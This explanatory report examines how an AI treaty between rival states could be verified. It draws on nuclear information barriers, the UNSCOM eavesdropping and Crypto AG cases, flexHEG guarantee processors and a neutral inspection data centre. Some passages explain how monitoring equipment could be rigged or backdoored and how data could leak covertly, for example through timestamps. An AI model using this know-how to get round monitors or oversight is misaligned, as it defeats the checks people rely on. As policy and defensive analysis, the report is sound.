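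An *information barrier* is a device that compares a secret reading with an agreed standard inside a sealed box and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. Britain and Norway began developing one together in 2007. According to their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the device estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. If the ratio is above an agreed threshold, the material passes and counts as weapons-grade. Confidential computing applies the same principle to a safety test on a secret AI model.

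The two countries tested the device on real plutonium in 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They improved its accuracy and retested it in 2014 on internationally recognised samples. By then it could confirm the presence of weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the countries had not settled how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field, where a failed test could mean cheating, an unusual container or a faulty detector.

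### Whose electronics

Inspectors might suspect that a warhead detector supplied by the host has a hidden switch that makes every container pass, while the host might suspect that one supplied by the inspectors records the secret readings. American and Russian laboratories have tried both arrangements. The Americans demonstrated their own system to Russian experts at Los Alamos in 2000, and a Russian weapons laboratory demonstrated one it had built, with American support, at Sarov in 2009.

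Electronics ordered from a neutral country may not be trustworthy either, since the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. Britain and Norway instead jointly designed the hardware and software for a warhead detector so that each could check the equipment, according to slides from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2016). They used standard commercial components and kept the detector cheap and modular.

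A host would normally refuse to let a detector leave after it had measured a warhead, because its memory might hold the secret reading. So the inspectors can't take apart the detector they relied on. Random selection partly solves this. Suppose the host builds ten identical detectors, and the inspectors pick five at random to take home and one of the remaining five to use. If the host rigged a single detector, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors use it. Rigging more would lower the host's chance of success, because the inspectors would probably take a rigged one home. The same method would protect a host from detectors that the inspectors had built.

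This works better than sampling AI chips because a treaty needs relatively few detectors, and destroying half of them is practical. It still depends on the inspectors recognising a rigged detector. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) are working on ways to detect tampering without relying on a visual search. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on comparing how different gamma detectors respond to a large number of unusual inputs. A detector that behaves differently from the others would warrant closer inspection. The method would probably miss a hidden function if it waits for one rare signal or is present in every detector.

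Another option is to use a processor so simple that inspectors can understand all of it. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser presented an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II. It has about 3,500 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100, and hobbyists have photographed and simulated the whole circuit. Kütt and Glaser also argued that nobody making these chips decades ago had any reason to rig them for warhead inspections. Buyers would still have to check that the chips were really old, since someone could put a modern circuit in a vintage package.

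A 6502 processor is fast enough to compare two radiation readings. In an AI safety test, it could release the result, but a much larger and less trustworthy processor would have to run the test.

### What happened in the exercises

Joint exercises by Norway and Britain showed that much else could go wrong. In June 2009, Norway played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and a British team representing the fictional country of Luvania monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon (United Nations, 2010). The two countries swapped roles in 2010, when Norwegian inspectors visited a part of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment that was not used for real dismantling.

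The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and only react to requests. The inspectors failed to identify routes someone might use to remove nuclear material, because they got no plans of the building and couldn't move around freely. The hosts also refused to explain how the containers were built, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether their seals would hold or whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. Fire and explosives rules made it harder for the inspectors to carry out their plans or even talk to each other. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both sides had to be able to follow the equipment while it was installed, used and removed.

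Britain and the United States had similar trouble in an exercise in 2010 and 2011. Los Alamos scientists quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* said that the two teams had "different expectations" and that the inspectors didn't expect to have to justify some of their checks on the equipment. The two countries were close allies with decades of nuclear cooperation, and their joint work had included a workshop on authenticating equipment in 2009 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017). American and Chinese teams would start with much less common ground, so they would need to agree on the exact tests in advance.

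In December 2011, experts from Britain, Norway, the United States and twelve countries without nuclear weapons met in London to discuss the results. They agreed that the technology and procedures needed major development before all parties could have confidence in them. No accepted method yet exists for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities or hidden functions.

### Eavesdropping through the inspectors in Iraq

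The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2023), a handbook on verification, treats Council-mandated inspections separately from bilateral treaties. Iraq had lost the war and was under severe economic sanctions, whereas China and the United States could each refuse an agreement.

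UNSCOM had few resources of its own. Governments lent it many of its inspectors and paid their salaries, and the United States flew U-2 reconnaissance aircraft for it. UNSCOM also put cameras in factories that could make forbidden weapons. At first inspectors had to collect the tapes, but from 1996 a chain of American-built radio relay stations sent the pictures to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad.

On 6 January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. UNSCOM knew about part of the eavesdropping. Its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, had approved the use of radio scanners by some inspectors from 1996, to learn whether Iraqi security units were moving evidence before inspections. Those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so their conversations were useful to the United States, which wanted to overthrow him. In 1998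 the United States replaced the scanners with an automatic device and sent the recordings to the NSA. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who led the search for hidden weapons, complained that UNSCOM got little information back.

On 2 March, the *Post* reported a more serious operation. It said that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The system would have been a backdoor even if the cameras did only what they were supposed to do, because the hidden function was in the equipment that relayed their pictures. In an AI treaty, the servers and network links that forward signed reports would need as much inspection as the devices that produce them.

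American officials, speaking anonymously, told *The New York Times* in January that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. The State Department maintained that the only purpose of American help to UNSCOM was to find forbidden weapons. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. A spokesman for UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said the UN had rumours but no evidence, and that the charges, if true, would damage its disarmament work. The US government does not appear to have officially confirmed the hidden antennas.

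### How much the spying mattered

The inspections had already stopped when the reports came out, so the reports can't have been the cause. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM in October 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return. The Security Council's inspectors didn't work in Iraq again until November 2002.

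Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the reported eavesdropping began. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph equipment from its nuclear programme. It hid its biological weapons programme until 1995. After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators found that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran unsure about Iraq's weapons. Iraq also had less reason to cooperate once American officials suggested that sanctions would stay while he was in power.

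Suspicion of spying still played some part. In November 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors and accused them of espionage. The later reports suggest the accusation was partly true, though it may also have been an excuse, as many governments believed. The spying probably harmed UNSCOM's standing with other governments more than its relations with Iraq, which were already very bad. Russia called for Butler's removal, and UNSCOM lost the support it needed in the Security Council.

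In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, Russia, France and Malaysia abstained. The resolution made the inspectors international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. The resolution also called for recruiting them from as many countries as possible.

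| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the inspectors | Often their own governments, which lent them to the UN | The UN |
| Who paid them | Often those governments | The UN, from Iraqi oil revenue |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with governments | Accepted from governments, with a policy of giving none in return |
| High-altitude photography | American U-2s | American U-2s and French Mirages |

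Iraq rejected UNMOVIC for almost three years despite the new rules, and gave way only when the United States was threatening to invade. This is further evidence that the spying wasn't its main reason for refusing inspections. It also makes Iraq a poor test of whether independent staff would persuade a reluctant government. China and the United States would be under much less pressure to accept inspectors they suspected of spying, so a similar scandal could do more damage to an AI treaty.

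The new rules dealt mainly with people and information. UNMOVIC still relied on American aircraft, and employing its inspectors directly would not have revealed an antenna hidden in an American-built relay station. To guard against this, it would have had to take apart a sample of the equipment governments supplied, or build its own.

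## FlexHEG: a guarantee processor designed by both sides

One way to avoid hidden antennas in a rival's equipment is to build the equipment together. A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would apply this idea to AI chips. It would add a small *guarantee processor* that checks what the AI chip does, and a sealed enclosure that protects both from tampering. The design would be public, and the two governments could agree on the rules the processor checks and change them later.

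The idea for FlexHEG comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research funder. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, Dalrymple (2025) says the aim is security that the hardware's owner can trust, with no covert channel for surveillance. ARIA commissioned three papers, dated April 2025, that work out the details.

### The processor and the enclosure

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour putting the guarantee processor on the path that data takes to and from the AI chip, where it can read and block traffic. In existing servers, this could mean replacing the network card. The processor could then treat the AI chip as a black box and check it by repeating a random sample of its calculations, instead of relying on data the chip reports about itself. That would suit a treaty in which each side distrusts the other's AI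 chips.

Ideally, the guarantee processor would be as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. It would be small by AI standards but far more powerful than the old, simple chips that inspectors can photograph completely.

The enclosure might contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts through it. Showing that somebody opened the enclosure is enough if the device only has to report, but if it has to enforce rules, the enclosure must also destroy the AI chip before an attacker can bypass the processor. It could do this with a burst of high voltage or, more experimentally, a tiny charge of nanothermite, which burns very hot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping this mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

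The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and technicians couldn't open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break the best enclosures now available, though they can't estimate the cost per chip. So inspectors would still have to visit.

### One training run from start to finish

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations unless both governments approve a larger one. A Chinese company wants to train a model on 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full speed they would reach the limit in about 116 days. Petrie and Aarne's design would handle the run roughly as follows:

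1. Both governments sign firmware that contains the limit. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures and installs it.
2. The company declares which chips will work together and switches them off and on again to erase old data. Each processor starts counting from zero.
3. Each processor creates an encryption key and shares it only with the processors on the declared list, so other chips can't read the data.
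4. During training, each processor counts its own chip's operations. Whenever it sends data, it attaches a list of the chips that contributed to that data, with the highest count it has seen for each. The recipient updates its own list.
5. The processor records a fingerprint of any data that enters from outside.
6. At the end, a processor adds up the counts and signs a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The verifier doesn't learn the exact total.

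If the total reaches the limit first, an enforcing device stops the run. A device that only reports lets it continue but doesn't sign the statement.

The separate counts prevent double counting. If one chip does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would come to 5,000 instead of 3,000. The full list for 10,000 chips would take only about 300 kilobytes.

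Outside data is a bigger problem, because the company could split a large run in two and feed the half-trained model into the second run as "training data". An auditor could vouch for the data, or the device could accept only data whose fingerprint somebody had recorded months earlier. With a three-month wait, the company could still reach 10²⁷ operations through ten runs at the limit, but that would take more than two years.

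A rule that only requires counting operations is one of the easier ones to automate, but Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip can't determine whether someone searching for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them.

### Vetting an existing design

The third ARIA paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describes three ways to produce a device that both countries trust. The first is for both sides to examine an existing security chip. This assumes that the chip is good enough and that reviewers would recognise a backdoor.

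Commercial chips may not be secure enough, because companies design them quickly and to resist attackers less capable than a rival state. They are improving, though. In early 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing covered only a single server. Its Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. But Nvidia still designs the system and signs its firmware.

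Open-source designs are easier to examine. The ARIA paper suggests OpenTitan and Caliptra, both designs for a root of trust, and seL4, the core of an operating system. Google helped start OpenTitan, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, so Beijing might not regard either as neutral. seL4 comes from Australia and has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

Even a published design can arouse suspicion, as two American encryption standards did. The NSA advised IBM on the first, DES, in the 1970s. The published version had a short key and used tables of numbers whose design principles stayed secret. For years, outside researchers suspected that the tables hid a weakness. Around 1990 they found that the tables protected against a powerful attack that IBM and the NSA had already known about. The short key was a real weakness. In 1998 a machine costing less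 than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days.

The suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers, were better founded. The standard relied on two published constants that the NSA had supplied. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that would let them predict the generator's output. Reports based on leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicions in 2013, and the US standards agency dropped the generator the next year. Meanwhile, intruders had altered firewalls made by the American company Juniper, replacing one of the constants with their own, which let them decrypt traffic. Bloomberg later reported that the intruders belonged to a group linked to the Chinese government.

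Anyone could read the Dual_EC_DRBG standard, but it didn't show how the NSA had chosen the constants. Reviewers of a flexHEG would therefore need a reason for every design choice. Designers can justify a constant by deriving it from something nobody controls, such as the digits of pi. It is harder for them to show that they had no ulterior motive in choosing the spacing of wires in an enclosure.

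### Designing a new device together

If engineers from both countries designed the device together, they would have to justify each choice as they made it. The ARIA paper says this may be especially necessary for the enclosure, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography and harder to check by mathematical proof.

Joint design works best when both sides have roughly equal expertise. In the DES case, the NSA understood an attack that outside researchers took about fifteen years to rediscover. A country with a similar lead could give a plausible reason for proposing a component while knowing it had a weakness the other side couldn't see.

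The two governments would also have to let their engineers share sensitive knowledge, and the American engineers might need exemptions from export controls. Agreeing on who may take part could take longer than designing an open guarantee processor, which Petrie and Aarne estimate would require 10 to 40 person-years, a modest amount for the chip industry.

### Using a processor from each side

If the two countries can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same public specification. Every device would contain both and lock down if their outputs didn't match. Sandia proposed much the same for its seismic stations. The ARIA paper suggests the duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price.

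This design assumes that the world divides into two blocs that won't conspire with each other. Other countries could then trust the device without trusting either bloc. The design also assumes that neither side will sabotage the device. A rigged American processor couldn't approve a false report alone, but it could shut down a Chinese AI chip by giving a different result from the Chinese one. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk in a footnote. With three processors and a majority vote, one rigged processor couldn't stop the chip, but the third would have to come from a supplier that neither side controlled.

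Two processors with different secret keys can't produce the same signature, so the device would have to compare the unsigned reports and then let each processor sign. The signature method would also have to prevent the hidden messages that Simmons described.

A circuit also has to compare the outputs. Anyone who could tamper with it could make it ignore disagreements, so the device still needs an enclosure that both countries trust. The ARIA paper suggests putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

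### Building the other side's enclosure

American companies could also build the enclosures for Chinese AI chips, while Chinese companies build those for American chips. Each supplier would want its enclosures to be hard to break, because its rival would be trying to break them. A supplier might leave itself a secret way in, but the country hosting the chips could keep the supplier's people away from them.

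The ARIA paper rejects the same swap for the guarantee processor, which handles the AI chip's data and may check the chip's operating licence. If China's chips had American processors, a deliberate flaw in the licence check could let the US restrict the chips in ways China hadn't agreed to, even if no American entered the building.

The case for swapping enclosures is strongest when they only record tampering. An enclosure that can destroy the chip could contain a hidden timer that sets off the destruction without anyone visiting the site or sending a signal. Beijing might therefore accept American seals on its chips but refuse an American self-destruct mechanism.

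### Watching the factory

An agreed design is useful only if the factory builds it. Besides the supervised production and random imaging described earlier, the ARIA paper proposes stationing a representative of each major bloc on site and locking some machines so they can't make a different design without authorisation. The organisers would assign finished devices to customers at random, so nobody who slipped in a bad batch could choose who received it. They would also invite intelligence agencies to try to defeat the safeguards and reward them for succeeding.

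Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watching production publish its own list of the devices' public keys. A fake device would pass as genuine only if its key were on every list, so no single company could vouch for a fake, whereas Nvidia now could with its own certificates.

The choice of factory could be contentious. If TSMC made the guarantee processors in Taiwan, Taipei would have to admit officials from Beijing. The processors may not need TSMC's most advanced production lines, so a factory in a third country might be easier for everyone to accept.

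### Who can change the rules

The factory would install the public keys of the *approvers*, the governments that must sign any new version of the firmware and its rules. If these were the United States and China, either could veto a change. Each version would expire after, say, three months, because operators could otherwise avoid a stricter rule by never installing the version that contains it.

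If the two governments couldn't agree on the next version, every device would lock down at the end of the three months. The ARIA paper therefore proposes letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. With only two approvers, a majority means both, so either government could still block an extension. Letting either government extend the version alone would keep the chips running, but a government could then agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old version for its own data centres.

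| Arrangement with two approvers | Who can block a new rule | Who can stop the chips by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Versions expire; both must sign an extension | Either government | Either government |
| Versions expire; either can sign an extension | Either government | Neither alone |
| Versions never expire | Either government; an owner can also decline to install it | Nobody |

Secret extensions would be harder to make if each device reported its firmware version. The approvers could also keep their signing keys in guarantee processors that would not sign two conflicting versions, though the details need more research.

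Majority voting among many countries would remove the veto, but a majority could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in China. The ARIA paper predicts that major powers will insist on a veto for this reason.

A *baseline ruleset* would limit the damage from a deadlock. When the current version expired, the chip would switch to a restricted mode that might let small groups of chips run anything but larger groups run only approved models. A hospital's diagnostic system could keep working while large training runs stopped. But if nobody can revoke the baseline, nobody can force owners to repair it, so any loophole could be permanent.

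Dalrymple's original plan would also have restricted what future rules could contain, for instance by forbidding rules that make chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible at first, because somebody would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to check.

### Whether enforcement creates a kill switch

A flexHEG that needs regular renewal has a declared kill switch, as offline licensing does. Petrie and colleagues think a kill switch is reliable only if it works by withholding renewal, because the owner could block a stop signal. The two countries could share control of the switch. In the ARIA paper's worst case, one country secretly finds a way to free its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's.

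Enforcement has real advantages. Smuggled chips would still obey the rules, and a government couldn't abandon the limits overnight.

Reporting alone does not give one government the power to stop another's chips. If a chip's owner refuses to report, the other country has to respond with measures such as sanctions or leaving the treaty. But a hidden flaw in a processor on the AI chip's only data path could still stop the chip. To rule this out, engineers would have to put the processor where it could read data but not block it, which would make its readings easier to fake.

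The ARIA paper compares the two approaches with a simple model of a race between two countries. Cheating pays only if

*V* × (1 − *r*) × *p* > 1

Here *V* is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the treaty, *r* is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first country to cheat wins. If *V* is 1.5 and *r* is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when *p* is above 74%. Under a reporting treaty *p* should stay fairly close to 50%, because the other country can quickly detect the cheating and respond. Under an enforcing treaty the other country's chips would still be locked, so *p* could be much higher.

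The numbers are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the treaty, the threshold falls to 56%. The comparison still favours reporting if detection is fast. Petrie and colleagues also conclude that reporting without forced updates is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's plan.

### Prototypes and funding

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called the devices "conceptual" in June 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use from outside. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by Jonathan H. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites 2026 work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures.

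The largest published funding round found for flexHEGs is Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), which recommended $4.1 million in grants. Most of the money came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The engineering company Amodo Design was to receive $1.2 million, two projects at Earendil a combined $1.3 million, and TamperSec $461,000. Petrie and Aarne think building a working version for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* prioritizes privacy, for example in devices that would confirm a chip's country without revealing its exact location.

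Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls to create some of the demand for early versions. Washington scrapped the export framework they had in mind in May 2025, but the idea remains in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a proposal by the American think tank IFP for the same combination of enclosure and processor. Demand from export controls could pay for the engineering, but it could also make Beijing see the flexHEG as an American export control, no matter who later joined the design team.

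Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that add-on devices could be in use within two to four years if integration proved easy. New AI chips with the device built in would take roughly four to eight years to displace older chips in leading AI development. A treaty signed before then would need a verification method that works with existing hardware, such as the one in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

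## A neutral data centre verified by both sides

Under a treaty, the two countries could also leave the AI chips as they are and do the most sensitive checking in a separate building. Harack and colleagues proposed this in July 2025. A country trains its models in its own data centre, which issues cryptographic commitments (fingerprints) of the work. Selected records then go, encrypted, to a second data centre on neutral ground. Computers there compare the records with the fingerprints, run tests both sides have agreed on, report the results to both and delete the records.

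A country keeps control of its own chips, and no foreign government reads its code. But both sides have to trust the neutral data centre, so many of the disputes over chips, keys and staff would be about that data centre instead.

### One training run and its keys

Suppose a treaty bans training on certain data about biological weapons and requires every large model to pass a safety test. A Chinese company trains a model with a trillion parameters, which makes China the prover and the United States the verifier. (For an American model the roles would be reversed.) The run might go as follows:

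1. Inspectors from both countries check the equipment in the company's data centre and in the neutral one. They leave cameras and sensors behind to show whether anybody changes it.
2. The company enters its training plan, which consists of the data, the code and the settings, including the random numbers from which the model starts. Those numbers have to come from a source that both sides can check. Otherwise the company could start from a model it had already trained on banned data. The data centre signs a fingerprint of the plan and sends it to both governments.
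3. During training, the data centre regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model and issues a fingerprint of it. At two bytes per parameter each copy takes up 2 terabytes, but its fingerprint takes up only 32 bytes. The company keeps the copies.
4. The finished model and the saved copies can leave the data centre only under two layers of encryption. Removing one layer takes a Chinese key, and removing the other takes an American key.
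5. Washington picks 20 saved copies, and the company sends them to the neutral centre with the training plan and the finished model. The 20 copies take about nine hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.
6. Each side sends its decryption key to the test machine, in a form that only that machine can read. The machine opens the files and computes their fingerprints again. If one doesn't match, the company has substituted a file.
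7. The machine searches the data for banned material and runs the safety test. It also repeats short stretches of training from the saved copies, to confirm that the declared data and code produced the model. Both governments learn whether each check passed.
8. The machine wipes its memory. If the model passed, Washington gives the company the American key, and the company can open its own copy at home.

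| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key of each device in the company's data centre | The device alone, if its maker kept no copy | Signs the fingerprints |
| Traffic key for this run | Devices in the company's data centre, later also the test machine | Lets the test machine match the records to fingerprints of encrypted traffic |
| Chinese decryption key | The company, later also the test machine | Removes one layer of encryption |
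| American decryption key | Washington, later also the test machine and, after a pass, the company | Removes the other layer |
| Secret key of the test machine | The test machine alone, if its maker kept no copy | Opens the two decryption keys when they arrive |

Washington never gets the Chinese key, so it can't read the model even if it intercepts the files, but it can withhold its own key. Harack and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a company that has paid for a model will quickly address any doubts about it. In the worst case, the company never gets the model and has to train it again. The American key therefore gives Washington some power to disable Chinese AI, although it can't switch off chips. Negotiators could limit this power by giving a third party a copy of the key, with instructions to release it once the model passes verification.

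They could also drop the double encryption, since the fingerprints work without it. The company could then use its model at once, but if the model broke the rules, Washington would find out only afterwards. The neutral centre could instead approve each training plan in advance and issue a licence that unlocks the chips. This would prevent some violations, but it would bring back the question of who controls the licences.

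### What can still get out

Both data centres need a *digital perimeter*, a boundary that data can't cross unnoticed. The simplest kind is an air gap, where the building has no outside connection and couriers deliver encrypted files and keys separately. This makes both spying and monitoring harder, because cameras and sensors inside need a way to send out their data. If the building has a connection, devices at its gateway can fingerprint all the traffic. With similar devices around each group of chips, a cheat would have to defeat two roots of trust instead of one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes network taps for this kind of fingerprinting. The gateway can also encrypt all outgoing data with both countries' keys, so that stolen copies are useless to anyone without both.

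Each of these depends on knowing what is inside the building. Inspectors would compare the equipment and cables with the plans, then return at random times, whenever the verifier demanded it, and whenever the operator replaced a part. AI chips fail often, so these visits might be frequent. When a server needs closer study, both teams have to examine it together, because if they took turns in their own laboratories, the last team to have it could alter it.

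Both sides also need to inspect the code, but each will want to hide some of its own. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each side show most of its code and black out the sensitive parts. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine.

Harack and colleagues warn that a perimeter can't stop every leak. The prover could hide data in the last digits of timestamps or calculation results, which normally look like noise. As with hidden messages in signatures, the realistic danger is a leaked encryption key, since a whole model is far too large to leak this way.

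Beijing would also worry about what Washington's secret tests might reveal. Restricting each result to pass or fail would help, because a thousand such results contain at most 125 bytes. That is far too little to copy a model, but Washington could still design dishonest tests to learn a few specific things about how the model works.

Models that use outside tools are harder to verify. If a model searches the internet while it works, the connection can carry data in both directions, and Harack and colleagues say this may be impossible to verify. The scheme isn't enough by itself for these models. Testers could give the model a stored copy of part of the web, but they wouldn't learn what it does with the live one. This is a serious gap because companies now sell AI largely as agents that use tools.

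Some results will be ambiguous, and human experts could then look at selected records inside the neutral centre. The experts would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. They also mention having the experts live and work in isolation for years, but think this unworkable in most cases.

### What works now

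Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, have tried a small version of the test stage. In a pilot published in November 2026, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, in the protected part of a single Nvidia H100. The American nonprofit AVERI tested the model with secret safety questions that no model had been given before. The system was meant to keep the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from AVERI.

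This improves on an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which used five sample questions and GPT-2, a small public model. But Google couldn't easily rebuild its software from open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code it couldn't inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud that held the chip and provided the service that checked the chip's attestation. The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chipmaker work together against a user, and Washington could pressure both Google and Nvidia.

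A treaty would need the same protection to work across large clusters, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step, and to withstand attacks by a state. Nvidia didn't design the protection in the H100's generation of chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data centre believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

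They therefore judge that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Parts of the work could go faster. Separate devices for fingerprinting network traffic might take only months to design and install, although nobody knows what they would cost at full scale. Construction of a neutral centre could begin immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also say work on such a centre has to start well before a treaty depends on it, because the two sides might need years of collaboration to trust the equipment.

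### Whose chips fill the building

Scher and Thiergart point out that both sides would need to trust every company that supplied the centre's chips, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel. Using Nvidia chips would create unequal risks for the two countries, even if the centre were in a neutral state. When the centre tested a Chinese model, China's main worry would be a leak, and a closed building reduces that risk. When it tested an American model, China would be relying on American chips to check whether an American company had broken the rules. Closing the building wouldn't prevent the chips from falsely reporting that the model had passed.

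Baker and colleagues describe another way to divide control. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The prover controls the room, where it can block cables and radio signals, watch the operators and search them as they leave. A neutral centre could have two such rooms. Chinese models would run on American chips behind Chinese guards, and American models would run on Huawei chips behind American guards.

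Huawei's weaker chips needn't rule this out, because the centre repeats only a sample of the work. Repeating 1% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about four days on 1,000 chips that each manage 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. However, the company would first have to adapt its code to the other country's chips, and small differences in the arithmetic would make the results harder to compare. Washington might also refuse to let an American company's best model run on Huawei chips.

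*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a test environment that would repeat computations and cross-check the results, so that no one would have to choose between the two countries' chips.

### Crypto AG

Equipment made in a neutral country can still serve one side. Many governments protected their messages with machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. From 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, had an informal agreement with American intelligence not to sell secure machines to certain countries. The CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly became the company's equal owners on 12 June 1970, and the CIA became its sole owner on 30 June 1994, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The two governments paid $5.75 million for the company, and Washington then "controlled nearly every aspect of Crypto's operations", including hiring,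 according to the National Security Archive.

The company sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, the Daily Herald reported. It made secure machines for Switzerland and NATO members and weaker ones for everyone else, according to the Swiss National Museum's *The CX-52 cipher machine and an espionage scandal* (2020). China and the Soviet Union never bought from it.

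*The Baltimore Sun* reported in December 1995 that the NSA had influenced the machines, but the company always dismissed such stories as "pure invention", according to the Crypto Museum. The CIA's ownership became public only in February 2020, through an investigation by *The Washington Post* (Miller, 2020, *The intelligence coup of the century*) and German and Swiss broadcasters. By then the company had been sold and split up.

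The Swiss state was also involved. The Local (2020) reported from a parliamentary inquiry that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and later benefited from the information they collected. According to the inquiry's report, by the oversight committee GPDel (2020), the defence ministry informed the cabinet in November 2019. A host government could therefore promise neutrality in good faith while its intelligence service helped one side.

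The Crypto AG case is strong evidence against relying on a neutral supplier or operator, but weaker evidence against a building that both rivals inspect. Crypto AG's customers bought finished machines and had no right to examine its factory, designs or owners. In a neutral data centre, Chinese and American engineers would watch each other, and neither side could open the files alone. A similar operation would more likely work through a contractor that repairs the cooling system or supplies the guards. Both governments should therefore be able to investigate every contractor's owners, and no contractor should hold a key.

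### Choosing a host

Harack and colleagues want a host that isn't strongly aligned with either side, but they don't name one. Austria is outside NATO and already hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, but it belongs to the European Union, which has its own disputes with both countries. Switzerland belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, but it was home to Crypto AG. Singapore trades heavily with China, and its AI safety institute ran its own secret test in the Google pilot, but American warships use its naval base. Beijing might accept any of these hosts if its own engineers had full access, but probably not otherwise.

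The host could always seize the building. A treaty could give it a status like an embassy's, with its own guards, but the host would still control which people and equipment reached it. Each government might therefore keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers unilaterally. The evidence would survive because the prover keeps the original records and both sides have the fingerprints, so they could repeat the tests elsewhere. But a government under suspicion could use this right to halt verification. A treaty should at least treat an unexplained wipe as grounds for an immediate inspection.

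Washington could also put pressure on the centre by refusing to export replacement chips. A stock of spares, inspected and sealed before the treaty took effect, would reduce that risk for a few years.

Several centres in different countries would keep any one host from threatening to shut the system down. They would also allow a second opinion on a disputed result. But each additional site is another place where a model could be stolen, so it would be safer to send each model to one site and use the others only for appeals.

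A centre used only for tests gives its host little power. Harack and colleagues also consider moving much of each country's ordinary AI computing to neutral ground, where a country that broke the treaty could not take it back. Each country would then lose more by leaving the treaty, and compliance would be easier to check. But the host would have something worth seizing, and China would be placing scarce chips in a country that Washington might be able to pressure.

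### Two governments or an international body

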